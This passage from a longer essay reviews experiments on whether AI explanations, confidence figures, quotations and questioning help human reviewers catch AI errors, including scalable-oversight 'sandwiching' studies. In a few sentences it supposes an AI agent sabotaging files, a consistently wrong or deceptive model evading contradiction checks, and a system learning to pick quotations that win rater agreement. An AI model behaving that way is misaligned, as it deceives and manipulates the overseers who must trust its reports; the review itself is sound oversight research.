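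For people who saw the models' ordinary explanations, the AUC was about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained considerable information about the models' mistakes that the explanations did not convey. In a further experiment with 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. People were most confident in the answers after long explanations, less confident after short ones, and least confident after a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". But the AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, so the extra text increased people's trust without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

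*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a comparable gap between gains in confidence and accuracy on a related task, predicting a model's answers rather than finding its errors. When 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, seeing its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5 but their accuracy only from 61% to 63%.

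### Results that go the other way

The most encouraging recent result comes from *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), in which 23 expert trivia players competed in teams alongside 16 AI agents. For each part of a bonus question, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two agents, each with an explanation and a confidence figure, and then chose a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. Someone who always picked the better of the two agents' answers would have scored 78%. Teams abandoned a right first answer for a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time.

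These teams were clearly good at using AI, but it is less clear that the explanations helped them catch errors. Gor and colleagues report that explanations citing specific clues in the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon their own wrong answers, so these explanations reduced underreliance. Like relative self-reliance, the 1.7% figure excludes mistakes that people and AI shared. The players could also compare two agents, and when they changed an answer, they cited agreement between the agents in 55% of cases and an explanation in only 4%.

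Gor and colleagues also compared which features of explanations predicted right answers and which predicted people's choices. Coherent reasoning was a good sign that an answer was right, but people were more likely to choose an explanation that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording. Grounding in evidence from the question was the only feature among the best predictors of both. The researchers did not assign explanations at random, so better agents might have written better explanations. Even so, the results suggest that some explanations carry useful signs of error and that people often rely on other features.

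*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarises another favourable result, from von Zahn and colleagues. They found that explanations could help people judge what they themselves knew and decide what to delegate, provided that the explanations showed how the model's reasoning differed from the person's own. A paragraph that only argues for the model's answer doesn't show that difference.

The same explanation can affect people differently, depending on how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people decided on loan or job applications. When the AI was wrong and showed low confidence, people who did not much enjoy effortful thinking copied its answer 28% of the time if they saw a general rule from the model, and 11% of the time if they saw how each detail of the application had influenced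 the answer. Among people who enjoyed such thinking, the detailed explanation raised copying from 17% to 24%.

This result needs caution because it rests on 133 decisions and the study had no group without an explanation. The paper's regression coefficients also imply much higher rates of copying for the hiring task, about 81% falling to 62% in one group and 67% rising to 80% in the other. Both sets of figures show the same reversal, but its size is very uncertain.

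### What a calibrated figure leaves out

The limits of confidence figures are easiest to see when the figures are perfectly calibrated. In another invented example, a hospital's CT tool reads 1,000 scans and shows one of three such figures beside each reading.

| Confidence shown | Scans | Wrong readings | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 800 | 40 | 44% |
| **80%** | 150 | 30 | 33% |
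| **60%** | 50 | 20 | 22% |

A radiologist who rereads only the scans marked 60% or 80% looks at a fifth of the scans and can catch at most 50 of the 90 errors, or 56%. Rereading these scans is a good use of time because one in four contains an error. The radiologist will miss the other 40 errors, which are among the 800 scans marked 95%.

If a perfectly calibrated tool marks n(c) outputs with confidence c, n(c) × (1 − c) of them are wrong. Adding this up over every confidence level that the reviewer accepts unread gives the number of errors that are certain to get through. Because calibration is already perfect, the tool would have to become better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones to reduce this number.

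The display can also change which errors get through without reducing their number. Suppose the radiologist would catch half of the errors at every confidence level without the display, or 45 of 90. With it, they check the doubtful scans more carefully and catch 40 of the 50 errors there, but they check the scans marked 95% less carefully and catch only 4 of the 40 errors there. They now miss 46 errors instead of 45, and 36 of the missed errors are on scans marked 95%, up from 20.

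Checking less carefully may still be sensible if missing an error is less than 20 times as bad as rereading a scan. But if the reviewer is there to prevent a rare disaster, the confidence figure doesn't help them catch errors the tool is confident about.

How much this matters depends on how many errors a system makes with high confidence. Bansal and colleagues' experiment had few. The AI's confidence was above about 89% for 25 of the 50 reviews in each set, and only one of its eight errors was among those 25, so the confidence figure pointed towards the other seven. The researchers suggest that high-confidence errors, which they call "unknown unknowns", might have been difficult and time-consuming for people to find because they were so rare.

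People do catch confident errors when they know the answer. For one of the trivia questions, teams had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent made an arithmetic error and answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The team had already answered nitrogen and kept that answer. A player who knew no chemistry and went by the confidence scores would have chosen carbon. The agents' scores were poorly calibrated against each other, and the few decisions in which teams relied on them were right only 52% of the time.

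### Better-placed trust without better answers

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people would judge a model's answers better if its wording matched its internal confidence. They used the experiment in which explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and kept only the cases where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In those cases, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people who had seen the ordinary explanations.

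Participants in the multiple-choice experiments then answered the questions themselves, and the matched wording made no difference to their accuracy. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but couldn't find a better one. Many of the questions required specialist knowledge that they lacked. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

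This is more promising for oversight than the accuracy figures suggest. A reviewer who can send a doubtful answer to a specialist, or stop an action from going ahead, doesn't need to know the right answer. Wording that matches the model's internal confidence might help that reviewer catch more errors, at least those where the confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues did not give people that option, and they selected the matching cases afterwards instead of showing a new group a model that always expressed its confidence accurately. Reviewers who rely only on the model's stated confidence also can't tell right answers from wrong ones any better than its internal confidence does, and at an AUC below 0.8, many wrong answers still get higher confidence than right ones.

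Bansal and colleagues saw something similar when they varied explanations according to the AI's confidence. Participants saw only the reasons for the AI's answer when its confidence was high, but also saw reasons for its second-choice answer when its confidence was low. People became less inclined to agree with the low-confidence recommendations, as intended, but their final answers did not become significantly more accurate.

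Overstating an AI's confidence can even improve the accuracy of people's decisions. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes an experiment by Vodrahalli, Zou and colleagues in which people answered either-or questions, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their answers. Exaggerating the AI's confidence, for example by showing 80% instead of 70%, raised their accuracy by about 2% to 6% across four tasks. The AI was better at the tasks than the participants, who had been giving its original figures too little weight. The display also exaggerated the AI's confidence when its advice was wrong, which sometimes led people into errors. A developer who tuned a display to make users more accurate could therefore end up discouraging the doubts an overseer needs.

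Koch reports that Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence an AI expressed, and that the effect persisted after the AI was gone. If this happens to reviewers, seeing an AI state 95% confidence might make them less likely to act on their own suspicions.

### How often the aids help

Whether these aids "rarely" raise the catch rate, as premise 1 says, depends on the aid. For explanations, Bansal's three tasks, Kim's comparisons with and without sources, and Schemmer and colleagues' hotel reviews provide six comparisons between people who saw an explanation and people who saw the same display without one. Resistance to wrong advice rose in one, the book reviews, fell in four, and didn't change significantly in the hotel reviews. The mazes of Vasconcelos and colleagues are another exception. These few well-known experiments aren't a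 representative sample, but they make it hard to argue that explanations usually help people catch errors.

The exceptions suggest that success depends on whether the reviewer can check the answer. People could judge most of the misclassified book reviews for themselves, and anyone can follow a path through a maze. When explanations were contradictory, the contradictions were themselves evidence against them. Jain and colleagues' ten-condition fact-checking study also bears on this possibility. Sources fit the same pattern. Kim and colleagues found that they had a clear benefit, so it would be unfair to say that sources rarely help.

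The case for premise 1 is less direct for confidence displays. Everyone who had the AI's help in Bansal's experiment saw a confidence figure, so comparing them with people working alone cannot separate the effect of the figure from the effect of the recommendation. Cau and Spano found that when the AI was right, people's odds of deciding correctly were almost three times as high if it showed high rather than low confidence, but their analysis of wrong advice covered only low-confidence cases. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that wording matched to the AI's confidence could help people notice some errors. The arithmetic of calibration limits that help, and the limit is tighter for systems that make a larger share of their errors with high confidence.

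Some of the experiments that found no effect may also have been too small to detect one. With 308 wrong answers in each condition and a catch rate of 22%, Kim and colleagues had about an 80% chance of detecting a rise of ten percentage points, if we treat the answers as independent. They could easily have missed a rise of five points, since detecting that with the same probability would take about 1,160 wrong answers per condition. Asking more people about the same dozen questions wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the result would still depend on which errors those questions contained. The evidence that explanations do harm has the same weakness.

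## Whether the reviewer can check the answer

An explanation doesn't necessarily give a reviewer a way to find out whether an AI's answer is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that this accounts for most of the disappointing results. In their view, an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and most explanations don't. On this account, the important property is checkability, meaning how easily and reliably a given reviewer can test whether an output is right.

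### A drawn route and a list of features

Fok and Weld's model case is again a maze with the AI's route drawn in. If the AI only says that there is a way through, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer, so most people will either trust it or ignore it. Checking a drawn route is much easier. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science. Nobody knows a fast general way to solve these problems, but a computer can quickly check a proposed solution.

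Suppose a tool predicts that a defendant will commit another crime, and lists the features that most influenced the prediction, such as age and number of previous arrests. A judge can learn something about the tool from the list, but can't use the list to find out whether this defendant will reoffend. The list may strengthen the judge's intuitions if it matches them, and if it doesn't, Fok and Weld think people often find it easier to explain the difference away.

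Highlighting the text behind an AI tool's answer can help a reviewer check some answers more than others. If the tool gives a composer's birth date and highlights it in a trusted encyclopedia, the reviewer can confirm the date by reading the passage. If it calls a film review favourable and highlights the word "brilliant", the reviewer can see what the tool responded to, but the critic may have meant the word sarcastically.

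Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments. In eight of them, people with an AI and its explanations outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. In three of those eight, people also outperformed both when they were given only a recommendation and a confidence figure, so the explanation may have added nothing. The other five involved mazes, trivia, questions about Wikipedia articles, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. Fok and Weld say the explanation helped people verify the answer in all five.

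The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allow verification. Written arguments for an answer appear among both the successes and the failures, so the decision wasn't always obvious. A prediction made in advance would be a better test, and they offer one about a task where people must find the nearest of a maze's three exits. They expect that drawing a route to the AI's chosen exit won't help, because it doesn't show that the other two are farther away. Drawing the shortest route to each exit should help, because people could compare the three.

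Some explanations can expose an error without proving an answer right. For example, if a tool flags a bleed but highlights a harmless calcium deposit, the doctor can see the mistake. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this rarely helps. An AI can be wrong for a plausible reason, so the explanation doesn't look odd. It can also be right for a bad reason, and the doctor may then reject a correct diagnosis.

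Their theory concerns the quality of final decisions rather than the catch rate, and one of their examples shows that the two can differ widely. An AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let people tell whether it is right. With its help, Avery's accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, and Blake's rises from 50% to 55%. Both catch every one of the AI's errors, so even Blake, who classifies images poorly, would be a perfect overseer of this AI.

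### The effort of checking

Even a reviewer who can check an answer may not bother. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the ease of accepting the AI's answer. If so, they should check more when checking is easier or when a right answer is worth more to them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five maze-solving experiments with 731 people in total. The mazes were grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Each had four possible exits, and a simulated AI recommended one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilots. When it was wrong, its route went through a wall.

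In the first experiment, people who saw only the recommendation overrelied more on the medium mazes than on the easy ones. Drawing the route reduced overreliance on the hard mazes but had no detectable effect on the others. Vasconcelos and colleagues estimated the reduction, as a coefficient in a statistical model rather than a percentage, at 1.74 for hard mazes (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76), 0.92 for medium ones (−0.31 to 2.08) and 0.16 for easy ones (−1.68 to 2.17).

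These estimates rise with difficulty, as their account predicts, and a real rise would count against premise 4. But the intervals overlap a great deal, and the one for easy mazes is wide enough to include the effect found on hard mazes. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that drawn routes help on hard mazes than that their benefit grows with difficulty.

The next two experiments varied how hard the explanation was to check. Some people got the route as written directions ("left, up, right, up" and so on), which they had to trace through the maze. They overrelied about as much as people who saw no explanation, and more than people who saw the drawn route. In the version that was easiest to check, the route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw it.

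People also overrelied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last experiment, people could choose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only a recommendation and earning less for solving one with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions. This fits the idea that people value explanations for the effort they save.

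The mazes were ideal for the theory in that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, which a person who followed the line was bound to find. Real explanations seldom expose mistakes this reliably. Vasconcelos told Stanford HAI, in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than doing the task by hand, and perhaps need to build more.

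### Making people think first

Designers can also make it harder to go along with the AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed the idea from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt a doctor's first impression. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. It was right about the ingredient 75% of the time.

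Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table combines the last three groups because Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace, when the AI was wrong | Chose the right one | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
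| **No AI** | 49% | – |
| **Suggestion and explanation shown at once** | 8% | 64% |
| **Made to think first** | 27% | 48% |

Making people think first raised the catch rate from 36% to 52%, but people who never saw the AI's suggestion still did far better on the same meals. Accuracy over all the meals was 57% with the delay and 56% without it. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, those averages imply that people did slightly worse with the delay when the AI was right, at about 67% compared with 72% without it.

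The AI's errors here were fairly easy to check. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates, so if the plate held rice, its list of ingredients left out the rice. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed. Yet 92% of people who saw the suggestion at once missed the right ingredient, which suggests that an easy check isn't enough if nothing prompts people to make it.

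People also disliked the designs that helped them catch the system's errors. Those who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose the design users preferred could easily pick the one with which they catch fewer errors. Making people answer before they see the advice does not always help either. Doctors in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment caught fewer errors when they had to do this.

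### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried another approach, giving reviewers the evidence an AI had found but withholding its conclusion. The reviewers judged whether sentences written by a chatbot were accurate, a task developers already pay people to do. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and the majority rating served as the correct label.

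The researchers trained a model to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web, select verbatim quotations, reason about each claim, and rate the sentence accurate or inaccurate. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the majority rating as its verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with the verdict as its confidence. The model was right on 87.7% of sentences. Paid workers recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

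But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Using people's majority vote on these 280 sentences and the model's answer on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, better than either alone.

Jain and colleagues tested which kind of help improved people's judgement on such sentences. They compared ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided, eight saw different combinations of search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence, and one saw opposing arguments from the AI, a simple form of debate. The table shows three of the groups. One figure is marked as approximate because I calculated it from the other averages.

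| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall | Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No help** | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| **Search results and quotations** | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| **The same, with reasoning and a verdict** | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Each sentence was either accurate or inaccurate, so a person who was right when the AI was wrong had in effect caught its error. The last two columns are calculated from these averages using the earlier formulas. Search results and quotations made people better at telling the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones. Adding the reasoning and verdict mainly made people more reluctant to disagree with the AI, and the catch rate was about 16 points lower than with no help.

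The harm seems to come from showing a verdict together with something that supports it. When the AI was wrong, people were significantly less accurate if they saw its verdict alongside either the quotations and reasoning or just a confidence figure. The verdict alone did no significant harm. Search results without selected quotations made no significant difference to accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong.

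The researchers detected no harm from the quotations, but they could have missed a loss of three or four points. Each condition produced about 470 ratings of sentences that the AI had got wrong, which leaves a margin of error of about six points either way. The overall gain from quotations (p = 0.023) was also the only significant one among nine comparisons with the unaided group, and it would not be significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

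A bonus prevented overreliance in the mazes, but not here. Jain and colleagues offered some people an extra hour's pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. With the bonus, unaided people were more accurate on the sentences the AI had got wrong (67.1% instead of 61.4%), but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still overrelied on it. Perhaps extra effort helps less when a mistake is harder to see than a line through a maze wall.

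### What practice changed

To measure the effect on the whole system, the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw search results and quotations. Using these raters' majority vote on the 280 doubtful sentences raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. But this round was open to people who had taken part before, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they reported results on, which may inflate the reported accuracy of every version of the combined system.

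A later round supports the suspicion about practice. People working without help scored 74.1% on the doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%, and the combined system reached 90.3%. Showing people quotations brought the combined score to 90.5% and made no significant difference on the doubtful sentences. People who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, scored 70.0% on those sentences, significantly below the unaided group. The evidence that verdicts can hurt is therefore stronger than the evidence that quotations help, at least for reviewers who have learned to search for themselves.

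Better reviewers could not have fixed most of the remaining errors. The reported percentages imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences it was confident about. Nobody reviewed those sentences in the combined system, and the errors in them make up roughly three quarters of the errors left at 91.3% accuracy.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* also compared passages from a search engine with explanations written by a language model. Its 80 participants overrelied on wrong explanations, but they were about as accurate with explanations as with passages, and they worked faster. Showing both was no better than showing the passages alone. Kim and colleagues' results with source links were similar. Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) also found that wrong labels from a language model misled people (*On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing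 Misinformation Assessment*). DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) found that fact-checking information from a language model can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*).

The time that explanations save is probably part of the problem, because a person who reads a summary instead of the passages finishes sooner by skipping the check. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, every kind of help made people slower. Search results and quotations made their checks more accurate but slowed them more than most other kinds did.

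### Hard to find and hard to check

More capable systems will produce answers that people could not have found themselves. Whether people can still check them depends on the kind of answer.

| Output | What a reviewer can test cheaply | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal proof** | Whether every step follows, using proof-checking software | Whether the theorem means what the reviewer intended |
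| **Program with tests** | Whether it passes | How it behaves in situations the tests leave out |
| **Reported security hole** | Whether the attack works | Whether there are other holes |
| **Long research report** | Any single fact or quotation | What the report omits, and whether its conclusions follow |
| **Forecast** | The data and arithmetic behind it | What will happen |
| **Judgement of intent** | What a person or system did | Why |

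A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a computer to check each step. The check is just as reliable when the proof was hard to find or when its author was a machine far more capable than any mathematician. Premise 4 is therefore false for work like this. The reviewer still has to read the theorem to make sure it is the right one, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is useless.

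Running tests takes similarly little effort but is less conclusive. A failed test shows that something is wrong, but a passed one shows only that the program works in that case. Fok and Weld describe a similar asymmetry in mazes, where a route through a wall doesn't prove that there is no legal route. One example can establish that something exists, but establishing that it doesn't exist takes a thorough search. This is a problem for oversight because the assurances people most want from a capable system are often that something doesn't exist, such as a security hole in its code or a dangerous interaction with a drug.

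Long reports are hard to check. Jain and colleagues had people judge single sentences, partly because the correct labels were easier to establish. With quotations to help, people rated about 15 sentences an hour. At that pace, one person would need around 27 hours to check a report with 400 factual sentences, not including the time to check whether those sentences supported its conclusion.

Forecasts are hard to check for a different reason. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical details, one of whom repays while the other defaults. A reviewer couldn't have learned which one would default from any explanation of the AI's prediction, because the applicants' details didn't contain that information. Even afterwards, one outcome is little evidence of whether a 70% forecast was a good one. Reviewers can measure the system's calibration by scoring hundreds of past forecasts, but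 this doesn't identify which of today's forecasts is wrong.

When an AI agent deletes a file and a reviewer must decide whether it was a mistake or sabotage, the reviewer needs to know what produced the action. An unfaithful explanation, meaning one that doesn't accurately reflect how the AI reached its decision, would mislead the reviewer about this. Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision, since a route through a maze is good or bad however the AI found it, but that argument doesn't carry over to questions about intent.

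People also disagree about whether anyone can check judgements of value. In an online discussion of the Google DeepMind research, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argued that people must ultimately confirm whether an AI's actions fit human values, because those values are their own. A commenter replied that people's answers change with context and framing, so their verdicts are not a fixed standard to check against. Bridgers and colleagues conceded that people can misjudge their own values under poor conditions, and suggested that deliberation and expert judgement could help.

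Whether an answer can be checked also depends on the reviewer. Psychologists have found that one group member with the right answer can win over the rest on problems such as mathematical puzzles. Fok and Weld cite the conditions for this, one of which is that members who can't solve the problem must know enough to recognise a correct solution. A chemist can check a proposed synthesis that a layperson could only trust or distrust. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for work that has no mechanical test and whose correct solutions the reviewer can't recognise.

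### Evidence that the AI selects

When an AI gives reviewers evidence instead of a verdict, it still chooses which evidence they see. Suppose a system claims that a drug prevents strokes and quotes three trials that found a benefit. A reviewer can confirm that the quotations are genuine, but the system may have left out five trials that found no benefit. To discover this, the reviewer would have to repeat the search, which is most of the work the system was supposed to save.

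The harder the system looked for support, the weaker the quotations are as evidence. Suppose a reviewer thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false. If an even-handed search finds three supporting quotations for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, finding them raises the probability that the claim is true to 80%. A system that searches only for support might find three for 99% of true claims and 90% of false ones. The same quotations then raise the probability to just 52%, but a reviewer who assumes the search was even-handed will still put it at 80%.

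Jain and colleagues' experiment partly answers this objection. When the AI's verdict was wrong, people who saw quotations from a run that had reached that verdict still did no worse than unaided people. This suggests that evidence an AI selects while making an honest mistake doesn't necessarily lead people to the same mistake.

But the conditions were favourable. The system guaranteed that the quotations were verbatim, the researchers warned people that the evidence could mislead, and people could see the other search results and look things up themselves. The AI's runs had also disagreed about each sentence, so the web probably offered material on both sides. When a model is confidently wrong, the evidence it finds may all support its answer. Nobody had trained this model to persuade people, either. A system rewarded whenever raters agree with it could learn to choose quotations that produce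 agreement.

A formal proof doesn't have this weakness, because leaving out a necessary step makes the proof fail. When a system presents evidence instead, the reviewer needs a way to find what it omitted. Another system could search for evidence against the claim, or a person could repeat a random sample of the searches. Both take more work than reading the quotations, and a second system helps only if it doesn't overlook the same things as the first.

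## Deferring to a system that knows more than its reviewer

A reviewer who can't check an answer directly can still question the system that gave it and compare its replies with what they already know. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports early evidence that this could work. People who answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable language model did better than either people or the model alone. If that result extended to much more capable systems, premise 4 would be in doubt, because reviewers could still catch errors in work they couldn't have done themselves.

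### The early success

The experiment used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model does better than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and researchers then use experts, or in this case an answer key, to check how well they did. The non-experts are in the same position as anyone would be with a system more capable than any expert, except that their answers can still be checked.

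Bowman and colleagues used two sets of questions, one from school, university and professional exams and the other about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes to consult the stories, too little time to read them. The model was a chat assistant built by the AI company Anthropic.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| **People alone** | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| **Model, asked directly** | 57.2% | 59.2% |
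| **Model, with the best prompting method** | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| **People with the model** | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| **Experts (published estimates)** | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants described something close to cross-examining the model. On the exam questions, they asked for particular facts before asking for the answer, asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, and restarted the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. On the story questions, they asked for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

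The numbers come from only four people per task, each answering 100 questions with the model's help. Five people had worked on each task, but the researchers dropped the one who, unaided, did far better than the model. They had good reason to, since sandwiching needs people who know less than the model, but this also removed the participants whom the model was least likely to help. The others saw the correct answer after every question, and people supervising a superior system couldn't count on such feedback. The feedback probably taught them little, since their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves.

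The participants' confidence is a bigger worry for oversight. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the model's help, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the researchers combined the four people's answers into a weighted vote, 84 of the 100 exam questions reached the maximum confidence of 99%, and 81% of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues did not claim that their method would be good enough for more capable systems. They reported that participants sometimes accepted plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little to question them.

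### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

A later analysis of the transcripts from *Confirmation bias*, by the same researchers, found a pattern that doesn't fit the cross-examination story very well. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They were also less accurate when they sent more than one message or restarted the conversation. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same patterns.

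The researchers suggest that participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise gone along with the model. This simpler strategy would do better than either the person or the model alone, without anyone having to judge whether the model's reasoning was sound.

A rough calculation shows that the strategy could account for the whole gain on the exam questions. Suppose participants knew 43% of the answers and guessed among the four options on the rest. They would score 57% alone, as they did. If they instead took the model's direct answer whenever they didn't know, and their knowledge was unrelated to the model's mistakes, they would score about 76%, almost exactly what Bowman and colleagues measured. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out that people and models tend to find some of the same questions hard, which would lower the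 figure, and that better prompting would raise it.

The transcripts don't prove that participants used this strategy. People probably talk longer about harder questions, and they might have done even worse on them without the conversation. The story questions also need a different explanation, because participants couldn't already know what happened in a story they hadn't read, and conversation length had no significant relationship with accuracy. Looking up the model's quotations may have helped on these questions by giving participants an easy way to check its answers.

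The trouble with answering if you know and otherwise deferring is what happens to it as models improve. Let *a* be the share of questions the model gets right, and *m* the share of its errors that the person knows to be errors. The person accepts all the right answers and corrects the errors they recognise, so

team accuracy = a + (1 − a) × m

Here *m* is also the reviewer's catch rate. The table applies the formula to two invented models.

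| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's accuracy (*a*)** | 60% | 95% |
| **Errors the reviewer recognises (*m*)** | 40% | 5% |
| **Team accuracy** | 76% | 95.25% |
| **Gain over the model alone** | 16 points | 0.25 points |
| **Errors passed, per 1,000 answers** | 240 of 400 | 47.5 of 50 |

With the stronger model, the team still does better than either member alone, so a researcher looking for complementarity would count it as a success, even though the reviewer misses 95% of the model's errors.

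The reviewer contributes less because the stronger model makes fewer errors and because the reviewer recognises a smaller share of them. Only the second is a problem for oversight. If *m* had stayed at 40%, the reviewer would have caught 20 of the 50 errors and the team would have scored 97%. The strategy therefore fails as oversight only if, as models improve, the errors that people recognise disappear faster than the others. That seems likely for factual questions, because things that many people know tend to appear often in the text models learn from, and because users complain about the mistakes they notice. In the extreme case, a model that knows everything its reviewer knows makes no errors that the reviewer could recognise from memory.

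The formula also overestimates how much the reviewer helps, because it leaves out false rejections, where the reviewer rejects a right answer. Once these are included, the team does worse than the model alone if the reviewer rejects more than (1 − a)m / a of the model's right answers. This threshold is 27% for the weaker model and about 0.26%, or one right answer in 380, for the stronger one.

### Two experiments on specialist questions

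The same researchers then ran two experiments using two-choice questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

In the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions. The model, GPT-3.5, had got three of these right and one wrong when asked directly. Participants gave a first answer, talked to the model for as long as they liked, and answered again. Their instructions included the questioning techniques that Bowman's participants had recommended. Half of them also began by reading two arguments written by the model, one for each answer.

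People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model. Afterwards they were right 69% of the time without the paired arguments and 73% with them, though the gap between 69% and 73% could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 75%. Overall, participants did significantly worse than if they had accepted everything the model said.

The paired arguments did seem to help when the model was wrong, which is the case that matters most for oversight. In those cases, people who had read both sides were more accurate than people who had not, and they were no less accurate when the model was right. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. People who had read both sides also gave less accurate probabilities overall, apparently because the others deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right.

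The model was wrong once for each of the 192 participants. According to the published counts, participants gave the right answer in 72 of those cases, a catch rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. By the formula above, rejecting more than 12.5% would make them less accurate than the model.

Even the 37.5% overstates what questioning achieved. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers first asked. In another 12, people made an input error, had outside knowledge, consulted a forbidden source or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, they caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. Skilful questioning therefore exposed roughly a fifth of the errors. Much of that success depended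 on contradictions, and the researchers point out that looking for them would be useless against a model that is consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

The second experiment gave people many more resources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 that they could look into to test its answer. All participants stated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, after reading it, and after their research.

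The lists didn't help. People with them scored 73%, and people without them scored 74%. When specialists examined the lists for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, they thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

More surprisingly, researching a question made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. The same was true of a second wave of participants, who could earn an extra $15 for each right answer. Over the whole process, people moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But many treated a lack of contrary evidence as confirmation. One participant who accepted a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

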